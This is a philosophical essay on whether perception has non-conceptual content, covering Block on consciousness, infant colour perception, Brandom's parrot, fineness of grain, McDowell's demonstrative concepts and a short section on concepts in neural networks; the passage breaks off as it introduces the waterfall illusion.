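# Non-conceptual content in perception: whether a system can have experience when it categorises what it does not know

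## The question and the distinctions it rests on

In the philosophy of mind, a mental state has non-conceptual content when it represents the world as being a certain way, although the person or animal in that state lacks the concepts needed to specify that way. Most of the debate is about perception, and mainly about whether seeing or hearing a thing depends on being able to think about it. A further question is whether perceivers who sort things correctly without knowing what they are have any experience when they do so. The usual examples are infants, animals and people with certain brain injuries.

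Four-month-old infants look sooner at a blue patch on a green background than at a green patch on a different green, even when experimenters make the two colour differences equal in size. An infant this young cannot say that anything is blue. On the evidence from developmental psychology that the philosopher Ned Block cites in *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* (2023), she very probably cannot think it either. Does she represent a colour, or do her eyes merely react to one? If she does represent it, does she know what she represents? And is there something it is like for her to see the patch? Answering one of these questions may not settle the others, and explaining why requires a few terms.

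### Content, concepts and knowledge

The content of a mental state is how it represents the world, and this determines what would make the state accurate. If it looks to you as if there is a red square ahead, your visual state is accurate if a red square is there and inaccurate if the square is orange or missing. Mere reactions can't be accurate or inaccurate in this way. Sunburn, for example, is a reaction to sunlight but doesn't represent the sun correctly or incorrectly.

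A concept is a constituent of thoughts that the thinker can use in inference and combine with other concepts. Someone with the concept of blue can think that the cup is blue or that the sky is not, and can work out that a green cup is not the blue one she lost. The Oxford philosopher Gareth Evans's generality constraint requires that whoever can think that a particular thing is blue can also think that it is heavy or broken, and that other things are blue. Some writers require far less, and grant a creature the concept of blue once it can tell blue things from other things and act on the difference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nonconceptual Mental Content* (2003) points out that evidence that infants represent the world would then automatically be evidence that they represent it with concepts. The infant at the screen, for example, would have the concept of blue by definition.

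To categorise is to give the same response, or the same internal label, to different stimuli of one kind. English speakers hear a range of acoustically different sounds as the consonant d. Hardly any of them have the concept of a phoneme, the unit of speech sound they are picking out, because, as Block remarks, people acquire that concept by studying some linguistics.

Categorising also differs from knowing. Factual knowledge, which psychologists assign to semantic memory, is knowing that something is so, including what kind of thing an object is, such as that the yellow thing in the bowl is a banana. Episodic knowledge is remembering an event as something one lived through, such as buying the banana this morning. A person can sort well but lack the factual knowledge that would normally go with the sorting. *On a confusion about a function of consciousness* (Block, 1995) describes LH, a Harvard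 student who could not recognise even his mother by sight after a car accident. When experimenters showed him a photograph of a face and asked him to find the same person among several others, he did almost as well as anyone else without knowing who the person was, even when the lighting, angle and expression changed.

### Phenomenal and access consciousness

LH surely had experiences of the faces he could not identify. Explaining what that means requires separating two senses of "conscious", and the standard way to do this is the distinction Block drew in 1995.

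The phenomenal character of a state is what it is like for a subject to be in it, and a state that has phenomenal character is an experience. Toothaches and the taste of coffee are examples. Block, who uses the term "phenomenal consciousness", concedes that he cannot define it without circularity and that the best one can do is point to it with rough synonyms and examples. He adds that differences in content often change the experience. For example, hearing a sound that seems to come from the left is different from hearing one that seems to come from the right.

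Block calls a state access-conscious if its content is poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. For example, when you see rain, you can conclude that the match is off, reach for an umbrella and tell a friend. Block treats the three conditions as sufficient together, but he does not make speech a necessary one because he wants to allow that chimpanzees have access-conscious states.

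Block includes the word "rational" to exclude blindsight. Patients with this condition have damage to the primary visual cortex and say they see nothing in a region of the visual field, yet they guess well above chance about stimuli presented there. Information about the stimulus plainly affects the guess, but the patient cannot reason from it until he has heard himself guess and believed what he heard, so Block does not count the guess as access. He says openly that he chose to use the term this way to suit his argument.

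Block finds several differences between the two notions. A state is phenomenally conscious because of how it feels and access-conscious because of what it represents, since only something that represents can figure in reasoning. Experiences also fall into types that have their feel essentially (every pain must feel like pain), whereas a thought that is accessible now may not be accessible tomorrow. Finally, Block holds that access, unlike phenomenal character, is a matter of function, because whether a content is accessible depends on what the rest of the system can do with it. Functionalists, who hold that a mental state is defined by its causal role, think phenomenal character is a matter of function too. Block allows that access consciousness is a good candidate for anyone who hopes to reduce experience to something else.

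Block uses an imagined case of access without experience, but only to show that the two concepts differ. He says he does not know whether any real cases exist. In his example, a blindsight patient has learned to prompt himself, so that he simply knows when there is an X in his blind field, much as some people just know what time it is. The patient, whom Block calls a "superblindsighter", can reason from this information and report it, but insists that it is not like seeing.

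Block's example of experience without access is more ordinary. You are deep in conversation, and at noon you realise that a pneumatic drill has been running outside the window for some time. According to Block, you were experiencing the noise all along and gained access to it at noon. He admits that this relies on introspection. I think his definition of access also raises a more serious problem for him than he allows. It requires only that a content be poised for use, and a noise you would have noticed as soon as anyone mentioned it seems to meet that requirement before noon.

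An experience whose content the subject cannot use would be a stronger case, and infants may have such experiences. According to a review of *The Border Between Seeing and Thinking* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Block now argues that infants consciously see colours they cannot conceptualise, and that a subject can therefore experience more than it can access.

Block drew the distinction to expose a fallacy in the argument that consciousness must serve to make information available for action. Several authors had drawn this conclusion from the fact that a thirsty blindsight patient will not reach for a glass of water in his blind field (an idealised example, since real patients seem to perceive too little form there to pick out a glass). The patient lacks access and presumably experience too, but the lack of access is enough to explain why he does not reach, so the case does not show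 that experience has this function.

### The conceptual constraint

Many philosophers accept what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the conceptual constraint, the rule that the content of a person's thought or statement should be specified using only concepts that person has. Suppose Maria believes that her car is in the driveway. A physicist could describe the same state of affairs in terms of particles, but that would be a bad account of Maria's belief because she doesn't think of it that way.

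The rule rests on the ideas that a specification of content should be faithful to how the subject apprehends the world, and that how she apprehends it depends on the concepts she has. Robert Stalnaker gives up the demand for faithfulness, and with it the rule. He identifies the content of a state with the set of possible worlds in which the state would be true or accurate. Few people other than philosophers have the concept of a possible world, so on his account all content is non-conceptual, including the content of beliefs as well as perceptions.

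Lifting the constraint for perception alone is different, because it keeps the demand for faithfulness but denies that a perceiver can apprehend things only through her concepts. We may then use our concept of blue, which the infant lacks, to say that her state represents the patch as blue, because that is how the patch looks to her. Conceptualists reject this because they hold that perceptual experience represents only what the subject has concepts for, though some limit the claim to part of perception.

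It is less clear whether "non-conceptual" describes a perceptual state or its content. Richard Kimberly Heck observed in 2000 that a perceiver might need no concepts to be in a perceptual state, and that the state might still have the same sort of content as a belief. Block agrees. He argues that the phrase "that circle" and the sentence "That is a circle" fit the same situations, but only the sentence can serve as a step in reasoning. Perception and thought, he suggests, could likewise share a content that is used differently in each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites José Luis Bermúdez and Josefa Toribio, who doubt that the question about states can be separated from the question about content. Toribio argues that if content must reflect how a creature apprehends the world, a creature without concepts cannot be in a state with conceptual content. On either view, the infant could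 represent blue without having the concept of it, so her case does not depend on which view is right.

Block also distinguishes having a concept from using it. A perceptual state is conceptual when a concept helps to fix its content, so an adult who knows what bananas are might still see one without her concept of a banana contributing to the content of that state.

The debate goes back to 1969, when Fred Dretske argued that there is a basic kind of seeing that requires no belief about the thing seen. Evans introduced the notion of non-conceptual content in 1982 and applied it to information from the senses, which he took to be unconscious until it reaches a system that thinks. In 1994 John McDowell replied that experience must involve concepts, because otherwise it could not give us reasons for our beliefs. Later defenders of non-conceptual content have mostly meant conscious perception,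 so they disagree with Evans on the point that matters for the infant. Block's 2023 book sides with these later defenders and argues mainly from experiments.

### Four claims about a system that sorts

Writers on infants and animals sometimes pass from one of the following claims to the next as if nothing lay between them:

1. The system responds to a category.
2. It represents something.
3. It represents something for which it has no concept.
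4. The state in which it does so is an experience.

A simple reflex can respond to a category. The pupil shrinks in response to a torch, a window or a headlamp, and it often does so even in a patient in a coma. This meets the definition of categorising, since different bright lights get the same response, but nobody takes the reflex for an experience.

Representing something requires more than categorising it, but it can also occur without experience. Someone in dreamless sleep still believes that the earth goes round the sun. The belief has content and is true, but there is nothing it is like to have it.

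Theories of early vision suggest that non-conceptual representation can occur without experience, even though it is supposed to be the kind of representation that perception has. In David Marr's theory, the visual system registers zero-crossings, places where the second derivative of light intensity changes sign, which tend to mark the edges of things. Ordinary perceivers have no concept of a zero-crossing, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that these representations function independently of what the person believes or wants. Although seeing the edge of a table is an experience, registering the zero-crossings along it, some stages earlier, does not seem to be one.

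McDowell and John Searle would object that such early states do not literally represent anything and have content only in an "as if" sense. If they are right, the example fails, and one needs a state that belongs to the whole person. Blindsight is the obvious candidate, but whether blindsight patients lack the relevant experience is open to question, and Block accepts their reports that they do only for the sake of argument.

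The infant's quick glance at the blue patch shows that she responds to a category. If her visual system puts different blues under one label, as Block believes, she also represents the category, and she does so without colour concepts if she has none. Infants also turn their eyes to a patch that differs in colour from its background, and they seem to get bored when the same colour keeps coming back. Block takes both behaviours to suggest conscious perception. But these are also responses, and inferring experience from them requires a premise about which responses only a creature with experiences would produce. Block wrote in 1995 that the burden of proof lies with anyone who doubts that dogs and babies have experiences. That seems right, but the presumption was in place before anyone measured how infants sort colours, and the sorting by itself adds little to it.

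## Reacting to a category and having a concept of it

Iron rusts in damp air but not in dry air. It responds in the same way to many different damp days, so by the definition of categorising it sorts its surroundings into two kinds. The American philosopher Robert Brandom uses this example in *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism* to show how little it takes to sort things. The hard cases lie between iron at one extreme and, at the other, a person who looks out of the window and judges that there is a tree in the garden.

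A thermostat's function is to turn on the furnace when the room cools to 60 degrees, so it fails if a lamp next to the sensor keeps the furnace off in a freezing room. Iron has no such function, so it isn't failing when it doesn't rust in damp air. Teleological theories of content build on this difference by holding that a state's content is determined by what the mechanism evolved, or was designed, to detect.

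A trainer can teach a parrot to say "That's red" when it sees something red. The parrot may say this on exactly the occasions when a human observer would, and unlike the thermostat, it has eyes and a brain. A pigeon trained to peck at pictures of trees has a harder task, because trees in pictures share no single colour or outline. If it also pecks at new pictures of trees, it has learned more than which training pictures to peck.

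The person at the window does more than any of these. Because she judges that the thing is a tree, she expects it to have roots and may wonder whether it is an oak. She will also change her mind if it turns out to be a phone mast disguised as a tree.

York Gunther argues in *Content, illusion, partition* (2001) that a state with non-conceptual content must be mental and must represent some feature of the world for a subject. On this account, the simpler devices don't have states with non-conceptual content just because they sort things without concepts. A refrigerator also lacks concepts, but its states are physical and not mental, so they don't have non-conceptual content. (Someone who thinks that all mental states are physical can read this as "merely physical".) Gunther's argument doesn't explain what makes a state mental, which we would need to know to apply his account to the parrot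 and the pigeon.

### Sellars and Brandom on the parrot

In his 1956 essay "Empiricism and the Philosophy of Mind", the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars attacked the idea that experience simply gives us knowledge. O'Shea (2017) explains in *'Psychological Nominalism' and the Given, from Abstract Entities to Animal Minds* that Locke, Berkeley and Hume disagreed about abstract ideas, but all three assumed that people are born able to be aware of certain sorts of thing, such as red, just by having sensations. Sellars rejected this assumption and argued that all awareness of sorts is "a linguistic affair". To be aware of something as red, as one of the many things that are red, a person needs the word "red" or some inner equivalent.

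On Sellars's account, having a concept requires speakers to use a word as they ought to, not just say it at the right moments. This includes applying "apple" to apples and not bananas, and inferring "x is coloured" from "x is red". O'Shea adds that Sellars later qualified his claim to take account of animal cognition, so the sentence from 1956 is a poor guide to his final view of parrots.

In *The Centrality of Sellars' Two-Ply Account of Observation*, Brandom says that iron, thermostats, parrots and people all have reliable differential responsive dispositions. These are dependable tendencies to respond in one way to one kind of stimulus and differently to others. A human observer's response, unlike the parrot's, is also a claim. When she reports that a ball is red, she commits herself to its being coloured and gives up the right to say that it is green. If someone challenges her, she can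 give a reason, such as that the ball is scarlet.

The parrot draws no conclusion from "That's red" and treats nothing as a reason for or against it. Brandom holds that a response expresses a concept only if it can serve as a premise and a conclusion in reasoning, so he concludes that the parrot does not classify the ball under a concept. On his view, the observer needs only the practical ability to tell what follows from her claim and what would count against it, even if she can't recite any rules.

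A creature cannot have just one concept if grasping "red" consists in knowing how it relates to "coloured", "scarlet" and "green". It would have to grasp several of these together. Teaching the parrot twenty more words would not give it concepts if each word remained a separate response to a separate stimulus.

In Sellars's story, John works in a tie shop and finds that he keeps calling blue ties green after the shop installs electric lights. He still feels inclined to say "green", but he learns to say "It looks green" instead. On Brandom's reading, John keeps the old responsive tendency but withholds his endorsement of the claim. The parrot differs from John in having only the tendency, since it never endorsed anything.

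One can resist this argument by rejecting its standard for concepts. Brandom also chose a parrot with very few abilities, and at least one real parrot had more. Boge (2024), in *Functional Concept Proxies and the Actually Smart Hans Problem*, describes the psychologist Irene Pepperberg's work with the parrot Alex, who answered questions about whether objects were the same or different in colour, shape or number. He succeeded with objects he had never encountered, and the tests included unfamiliar colours.

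Albert Newen and Andreas Bartels, whom Boge discusses, take Alex's performance to suggest that a concept requires "a minimal semantic net". On their view, a creature that has the concept of red must also have concepts of at least one contrasting colour and of two contrasting properties of another type, such as two shapes, which it can combine with the colours. They agree with Brandom that a creature cannot have just one concept, but they do not require it to give and ask for reasons. Alex's colour words were clearly connected with one another, because otherwise he could not have said in what respect two objects differed. The tests do not show that he treated his answers as claims he might have to defend.

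### Whether the parrot lacks concepts or experience

Even if Brandom is right about his parrot, he does not claim to have shown that it has no experience of the red ball. He describes the gap between the parrot and the observer as one between sentience and sapience. Parrots are "merely sentient creatures", while sapience requires classifying things under concepts. He also says that the difference between sentient organisms and artefacts that merely respond is not essential to Sellars's purposes in the 1956 essay. He therefore groups parrots with thermostats by setting aside their other differences, which may include whether they have experiences.

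Brandom ties the word "awareness" to understanding when he uses it to separate observers from thermostats. In a passage that O'Shea quotes, he says that specifically conceptual awareness requires something beyond being awake. Sellars allowed for sensations that are not themselves awareness of sorts, meaning kinds of thing. According to O'Shea, he held that sensations of red play a causal part when someone sees a red apple and are essential to having that kind of perceptual experience. Anyone who reads "awareness" as "experience" will therefore misread Sellars as denying that infants feel or see anything before they learn to talk.

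The conclusion that the parrot has no experience needs the further premise that experience depends on concepts. McDowell, who draws on Sellars, accepts this premise. He says that an experience that lets someone know there is something red and triangular in front of her is, like all experiences, partly an exercise of her capacity for discourse. The premise needs its own defence, and the parrot's behaviour doesn't support it, because someone who believes in experience without concepts would expect a trained parrot to behave in the same way.

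Brandom favours explaining representation through inference, so that a state gets its content from its role as a premise or conclusion. If this is the only way to have content, the parrot's states have no content, conceptual or non-conceptual. Defenders of non-conceptual content reply that a visual state can be accurate or inaccurate about a ball even if it never figures in reasoning. They can also point out that Brandom's example concerns what the parrot utters, and that the words may mean nothing to the bird even though its visual system represents the ball.

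### Dretske's notion of extraction

Fred Dretske's 1981 account approaches categories through the information a state carries, and does not mention inference. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, a representation carries the information that a thing is F in digital form if it carries no information about the thing beyond that and what follows from it. It carries the information in analog form if it also carries other information about the thing.

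*Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts*, a reply to Block's argument from infant colour perception, uses Dretske's related notion of extraction. A representation extracts a category when it, or a separable part of it, represents that category and nothing else, nor anything more specific. In the sentence "The spotted leopard is lying in the green grass", "green" represents the grass as green without specifying the shade. It is a separable part because it would make the same contribution to a sentence about an owl in a green tree. "Spotted" works in the same way, so the sentence extracts both categories.

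A photograph of the same scene also carries the information that the grass is green, but the part that shows this shows the exact shade too. Any piece of the grass you cut out will still have a particular shade. Similarly, you can't separate the information that the leopard is spotted from the size and arrangement of its spots. The photograph carries information about both categories, but arguably doesn't extract either one.

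Whether information is analog or digital depends on which fact is in question. The sentence "The grass is emerald" carries in digital form the information that the grass is emerald, and in analog form the information that it is green, because it also gives the shade.

Many philosophers think that perception is like a photograph and thought is like a sentence. Dretske wrote in 1995 that he could tell hundreds of colours apart by sense but had at best a few dozen categories for thinking about them. Heck doubted that anything strictly looks blue, because the experiences of a clear sky and a deep sea need not have any element in common. On this view, we use concepts to sort shades into categories after we perceive them. Block disagrees, because he thinks perception can extract a category without using a concept of it.

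Extraction is not sufficient for having a concept. In an old-fashioned thermostat, a metal strip bends by an amount that varies with the temperature, but the switch is either open or closed. If the closed switch represents anything, it represents that the room is too cold, but not by how much. This is extraction, yet the thermostat makes no inferences. The parrot's "That's red" is just as unspecific, because the bird says it about both scarlet and crimson balls.

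### The generality constraint

Evans's generality constraint is a stricter test. It requires that a creature that can think that *a* is F and that *b* is G can also think that *a* is G and that *b* is F. Evans's reason was that thinking of *a* as F draws on two separable abilities: the ability to think about *a*, which the thinker can use in other thoughts about it, and a grasp of what it is for anything to be F.

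The pigeon's pecking gives no sign of two such abilities. It pecks when there is a tree in the picture, and no part of that response corresponds to the tree itself rather than to what the bird takes the tree to be. Behaviour can provide better evidence, even without language. Boge reports an example from Elisabeth Camp in which a dog treats a second dog sometimes as a hunting partner and sometimes as a threat, and always treats a third as a threat. The first dog seems to represent each animal separately from its role, and to be able to combine the two in different ways. To pass Evans's test in full, it would also have to be able to regard the third dog as a partner.

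Infants are a disputed case. In Renée Baillargeon's drawbridge experiment, infants watched a screen swing through 180 degrees until they lost interest. Their interest returned when the screen seemed to pass through an object behind it, which suggests they expected the object to stop it. The psychologist Elizabeth Spelke credits infants who respond this way with an early concept of an object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that this ability may belong to a specialised system for tracking objects and may not be available for thoughts about anything else. If so, the ability violates the generality constraint, and the infants' representations of objects are non-conceptual, provided they are representations at all.

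A creature that fails Evans's test may still do more than react to what is in front of it. Beck, in *Between Perception and Thought*, gives the example of the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. If it returns to a flower too soon, the flower is still empty, and if it waits too long, a competitor may get there first. It has to combine how fast each flower refills with how long it has been since the flower was last empty. In experiments with artificial flowers, the birds timed their visits this way.

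The hummingbird can't see the distant nectar, so Beck does not count its representation of the amount as perception. He argues that the bird can do the whole calculation with approximate magnitudes and without anything structured like a sentence. In earlier work he argued that such magnitudes cannot be recombined as the generality constraint requires. If he is right, the bird reasons about things it cannot perceive without having concepts in Evans's sense.

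### Three views of what it takes to have a concept

The verdict on a creature therefore depends on how much one asks of a concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a minimal view, on which a thinker has the concept of an F if he can tell Fs from other things, from two stronger ones. A richer view asks for a full appreciation of the grounds for judging that something is an F. The most demanding view requires the thinker to be able to justify and defend that judgement. Applied to the cases above, with a toddler added, they give these results:

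| Case | Minimal view: can tell Fs from other things | Middle view: appreciates the grounds for judging | Demanding view: can justify the judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat, for cold | Only if it counts as a thinker | No | No |
| Brandom's parrot, for red | Yes | No | No |
| Pigeon, for trees | Yes | Pecking alone does not show it | No |
| Toddler who takes back "tree" on finding that the trunk is plastic | Yes | To some extent | Not yet |
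| Adult at the window | Yes | Yes | Yes |

On the minimal view, only a thinker can have a concept. Without that restriction, the thermostat would have the concept of cold and the iron would have the concept of damp. But the restriction means we have to decide which things are thinkers before we can apply the test, and whether the parrot and the pigeon are thinkers is much of what we wanted to know.

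The demanding view has the opposite problem. McDowell connects having concepts with being able to give reasons, which he thinks requires language. On this view, no animal or infant has a concept of anything. Critics reply that a creature may need only justified judgements to have concepts, whether or not it can justify them, and that one can recognise a justification without communicating it. Brandom's standard is close to the demanding end, although he asks for practical mastery of reasons rather than a theory of them.

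Suppose concepts are parts of thoughts that can be used in inference and recombined with other concepts. On this definition the minimal view is too weak, because a creature may tell trees from other things and do nothing else with the distinction. The definition does not, however, require the ability to defend a judgement in words. Alex may well have had such concepts, but the pigeon's pecking is not evidence that it has any.

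If the pigeon's visual state represents trees as such, its content is non-conceptual on the demanding view but conceptual on the minimal one, on which the infant's representation of blue is also conceptual. How we define "concept" does not affect which pictures the pigeon pecks at or whether it experiences them.

### Concepts in trained neural networks

Some philosophers have asked the same question about artificial neural networks, which learn to sort images or text by adjusting their many parameters to reduce errors. Boge argues that these networks form "functional concept proxies", which have the same causal role as concepts in a certain range of tasks but not in some tasks outside that range. A network might label dogs as reliably as a person does, then go wrong on a slightly altered task because it has not connected dogs with legs, fur and ears in the right way. The word "red", as Brandom's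 parrot uses it, might also be a proxy by this standard, since it works for labelling balls but fails when anyone asks what follows from a ball's being red. Boge allows that even an automatic door presumably has a proxy for a person, but the door's designers put it there, whereas networks can develop their own.

Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, is more willing to attribute concepts to networks, but he sets a lower standard for having one. A system need only apply the concept to the right objects fairly competently and perform the tasks that go with it. He concludes that networks probably learn some human concepts and some non-human ones. He rejects the popular idea that single units stand for single concepts, because such units often respond only weakly to the concept and do not play the concept's role in the network's predictions.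 Networks can also succeed for the wrong reasons, as when one learned to tell huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

Brandom's test would require evidence that a network's categories are inferentially related. Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, finds some evidence that networks can represent non-trivial inferential relations between concepts, although he thinks our ability to identify the concepts is severely limited. Even good evidence of this would not satisfy Brandom, who holds that a concept user must also undertake commitments and be open to demands for reasons.

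Boge is cautious about attributing concepts to networks for two reasons. The first is that concepts are flexible. A student who starts with a vague idea of epigenetics can keep connecting it with other things she learns, and Boge doubts that training a network to minimise one fixed measure of error produces anything comparable. The second is that there is little evidence that networks are conscious, and he thinks experience sometimes helps people use a concept, as when someone varies a triangle in imagination and sees that its angles must add up to a constant. He therefore treats a lack of experience as a possible reason to deny that a system has concepts, whereas the dispute about infants and animals is over whether a creature can have experience without concepts. He concedes that someone who accepts unconscious representations may reject the argument from consciousness. In his 2023 paper,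 he expected systems that take in several kinds of input to make it easier to defend the claim that networks have concepts.

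## Arguments that perceptual experience outruns concepts

The best-known arguments against conceptualism are about ordinary adults, who have plenty of concepts but may still see more than those concepts can capture. Most of the debate has been about shades of colour.

### Fineness of grain

If you put two slightly different red paint chips side by side, most people can see that they differ. Someone who isn't a colour expert would still judge only that both are red. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy labels two such shades red27 and red29, and hardly anyone has a concept of either. Evans suggested in 1982 that we can tell more shades apart than we have colour concepts for. Christopher Peacocke, Heck and others developed this into an argument:

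1. A person's experience represents the exact shade of each chip, since she can see that they differ.
2. She has no concept of either exact shade, only broader concepts such as red.
3. If she can have an experience without having the concepts needed to specify its content, that content is non-conceptual.
4. So the content of her experience is non-conceptual.

People can tell apart around ten million colours, while English has only eleven basic colour words. These figures, from Mandik's *Color-consciousness conceptualism* (2011), seem to establish premise 2, but the count of eleven leaves out uncommon words such as "azure" and phrases such as "light blue". Once phrases count, a person can keep building new colour concepts from old ones. Someone without the concept of vermilion might think of a shade as more red than orange and more orange than blood-red, a strategy that Mandik finds in David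 Rosenthal's work.

Mandik defends conceptualism by arguing that a person can conceptualise the shade of a colour chip by comparison, for example as more red than orange and more orange than blood-red. But many shades fit that description, and the chip seems to be exactly one of them. If there is a second chip next to it, the person can add that the first is darker. A chip on its own seems to look just as specific, though, even with nothing to compare it with.

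### The concept of "that shade"

McDowell also rejects premise 2, but for a different reason. In *Mind and World* (1994) he argues that the person has a concept of each shade, because while she looks at a chip she can think "that shade". Philosophers call this a demonstrative concept, which picks out a thing by pointing to it in thought and so can be as specific as what she sees. On this view, when she judges that the chip is red, she moves from a specific concept to a general one.

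Annalisa Coliva and Bermúdez point out that this reply defends conceptualism but gives no argument for it. It may show that she can form a concept of any shade she sees, but a conceptualist also has to show that she couldn't see the shade without the concept.

McDowell adds the condition, which has caused him trouble, that a real concept must outlast the sample, if only briefly. He thinks a thought needs some distance from whatever would make it true. Kelly (2001), in *Demonstrative Concepts and Experience*, traces this idea to Wittgenstein, who imagined someone saying "I know how tall I am" and putting his hand on his head to prove it. So McDowell says "that shade" expresses an ability to recognise the shade, and that this ability lasts at least a moment after the sample has gone.

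Kelly calls this the re-identification condition. He isn't convinced by McDowell's reason for it, but he offers one of his own. Suppose an examiner shows a man a triangle on the left and a square on the right, and the man always correctly says that they differ. The examiner then shows him the same triangle ten times, asking each time whether it is the shape that was on the left. The man says yes five times and no five times. Kelly thinks this man doesn't know what that shape is and so has no concept of it.

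With colours, Kelly thinks, many of us are in this position. You compare two paint chips, decide that one would suit the room better, and then drop them both. When you pick them up you may have no idea which one you preferred, although the difference was clear when you saw them together. Kelly's argument against McDowell is then short:

1. To have the concept "that shade", a person must be able to re-identify the shade reliably, at least for a moment.
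2. A person could tell two shades apart when she sees them together without being able to re-identify either.
3. So she could see a difference between shades for which she has no demonstrative concepts.

Kelly only needs such a person to be possible, because McDowell claims that experience must be conceptual. Diana Raffman had argued in 1995 that people actually are like this. Her evidence, as Mandik describes it, was that we can tell some pairs of similar colours apart when we see them side by side, but not when there is a delay between them.

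Later research also suggests that memory for colour is imprecise. Medical Xpress' *When the color we see isn't the color we remember* (2015) reports that a team led by the psychologist Jonathan Flombaum at Johns Hopkins University found people's memories of a colour to be biased towards the "best" version of a basic colour. But McDowell requires only that the ability to recognise a shade lasts a moment, so findings about memory threaten his view only if people forget the exact shade almost at once.

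Kelly considers several replies McDowell could make. One is to deny that anyone could see shades without being able to re-identify them. Kelly answers that once recognition depends on memory, nothing about perception guarantees that we can remember what we see in full detail. Another is to deny that someone who cannot re-identify the shades experiences them at all, which would make conceptualism true by definition.

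A harder reply to answer is that she has one experience of the difference between the chips rather than two experiences of exact shades. This reply also threatens premise 1 of the fineness-of-grain argument. Kelly says he isn't sure how to answer it, though he suspects that we can also see differences we couldn't re-identify. Block's *Just noticeable differences* raises a similar doubt about hearing. People with absolute pitch can identify perhaps 100 pitches but tell many thousands apart, and Block asks whether our skill at comparing sounds misleads us about how precisely we represent each one. If it does, our experience of a single chip may likewise be less specific than we think.

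Other conceptualists have questioned the re-identification condition. In 2005, Bill Brewer, who had accepted it along with McDowell, proposed revising it. In 2006, Philippe Chuard examined several versions and argued that a person can have a demonstrative concept without meeting any of them. While looking at the chip, she can judge that this shade is darker than an apple, that it is lighter than a Burgundy, and that it would be terrible in a bedroom, and she can draw conclusions from these judgements.

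If a concept is a part of thought that one can recombine with others and use in inference, "that shade" is a concept while the chip is in view. Kelly concedes that it seems to pass Evans's generality constraint. The man with the triangle may be able to think about the shape while he sees it, even if he doesn't know what it is in some fuller sense. Kelly's argument is therefore stronger against McDowell, who accepts the condition, than against conceptualism in general.

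### Whether the experience comes first

Heck's objection to demonstrative concepts is that a person can think "that shade" only because she sees the shade. If the experience explains how she comes to have the concept, Heck argues, the experience can't consist in having it. This objection, which philosophers call the priority argument, doesn't depend on memory. Joseph Levine makes the same point when he says that the seeing has to come before the pointing, because otherwise you don't know what you are pointing at.

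Brewer replies that Heck is looking for a cause where there isn't one. On Brewer's view, experiencing a colour sample just is entertaining a content that includes the concept "that shade", so neither comes before the other. This removes the circle, but it leaves open why the perceiver's concept is of this shade and not a slightly darker one. The obvious answer is that the sample looks this shade to her, but that seems to put the look before the concept.

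Heck also describes someone who seems to see a shade that doesn't exist in nature and that she has never seen before. No sample of it exists for her to point to, so nothing seems to make "that shade" refer to it. Yet she has an experience as of that shade, and it looks as specific as any other.

### Settegast's defence of McDowell

Settegast (2023), in *Fineness of grain and the hylomorphism of experience*, thinks these objections all rest on one mistake, which is to treat the sensory character of an experience, such as exactly how a red chip looks, as part of its content. Settegast holds, with McDowell and against his critics, that the content is purely conceptual and that the sensory character is only the form in which we receive it. In judgement, words carry the same kind of content. The "hylomorphism" of the title is the Aristotelian idea that a thing is a unity of matter and form.

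He gives the example of watching a magpie. As it moves, the colours and sounds you take in keep changing, but you perceive a magpie throughout. Since one concept can cover many sensory differences, an experience can be more fine-grained in its sensory qualities than in what it represents.

Settegast uses this to answer another of Kelly's arguments. A partly sunlit white wall looks different in different places, although the paint is the same. "That colour" picks out the same white wherever you point, so the phrase seems to miss the difference in how the wall looks. For Settegast, you see the whole wall as white, and only the sensory form varies.

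A related puzzle concerns three colour samples. You can't tell the first from the second or the second from the third, but you can tell the first from the third. The concept "that shade", formed by looking at the second sample, seems to apply to all three, including the two that plainly differ. Settegast accepts that the second sample can fall under more than one concept. He compares it to the drawing that people can see as either a duck or a rabbit.

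He also rejects the re-identification condition. He argues that people acquire lasting concepts by practice, and practice has to start with a first use. That first use must already have a pattern the person could repeat, so it involves a concept even if she never manages to repeat it. She can also work out later that she is thinking of the same shade as yesterday, for example by remembering that it was the first sample on the right in the second row.

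This saves the claim that all content is conceptual by leaving the exact look of a shade out of the content. But if a wall looks slightly darker than it is, your experience seems to get something wrong about the wall, and a state that can be accurate or inaccurate has content. Settegast could say that you go wrong only when you apply a concept, such as "that shade", to what you see. He would then have to explain why the wall can look too dark to someone who isn't attending to its shade. And he agrees with McDowell's critics that the way things look is more fine-grained than the concepts we apply to them.

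### Learning a concept from experience

Peacocke, Adina Roskies and others argue from the way people acquire observational concepts, such as the concepts of red and square:

1. People acquire observational concepts by having experiences of the things those concepts apply to.
2. An experience that explains how someone acquired a concept can't depend on her already having it.
3. So people can have the experiences from which they learn these concepts before they have the concepts.

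Someone who rejects premise 1 has to find another source for observational concepts. Roskies argues that rejecting the premise would commit conceptualists to an unacceptable form of nativism, the view that concepts are innate. McDowell doesn't want to say that concepts are innate either.

A conceptualist might instead accept premise 1 but say that learners start with simpler concepts. Tim Crane, in *The nonconceptual content of experience*, imagines a child and a scientist looking at a cathode ray tube. The child lacks the concept of a cathode ray tube, but both might see it as tubular, grey and shiny. Starting with simpler concepts could explain how the child learns what a cathode ray tube is. It doesn't explain how the child acquired the concept of grey, and the simpler a concept is, the fewer other concepts there are to build it from.

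Settegast questions whether the experience has to come before the concept. On his account, a person forms a concept and begins to have experiences with the corresponding content in a single step. Someone who already sees things as blue can start to distinguish "this blue" from other blues, and from then on her experience is more detailed in content. This explains how a general colour concept gives rise to more specific ones. The first colour concept is harder to explain, because the learner has no broader colour concept to divide up.

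Presumably she groups red things together because they look alike to her. Settegast would attribute that likeness to the sensory form of her experience, whereas Peacocke and Roskies would count it as content. The disagreement about learning therefore depends on the one about shades.

The argument also doesn't directly apply to people who already have the concepts. Once a child has learned what red is, the concept may become part of how red things look. Crane doubts that learning changes experience so completely. He argues that something in how the world looks to a child must stay the same when she acquires the concept of a cathode ray tube, or she couldn't recognise that this is what she had been looking at.

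### The waterfall illusion

If you stare at a waterfall for a while and then look at the rocks beside it, the rocks seem to drift upwards. They also seem to stay where they are. Crane argued in 1988 that this experience can't have conceptual content:

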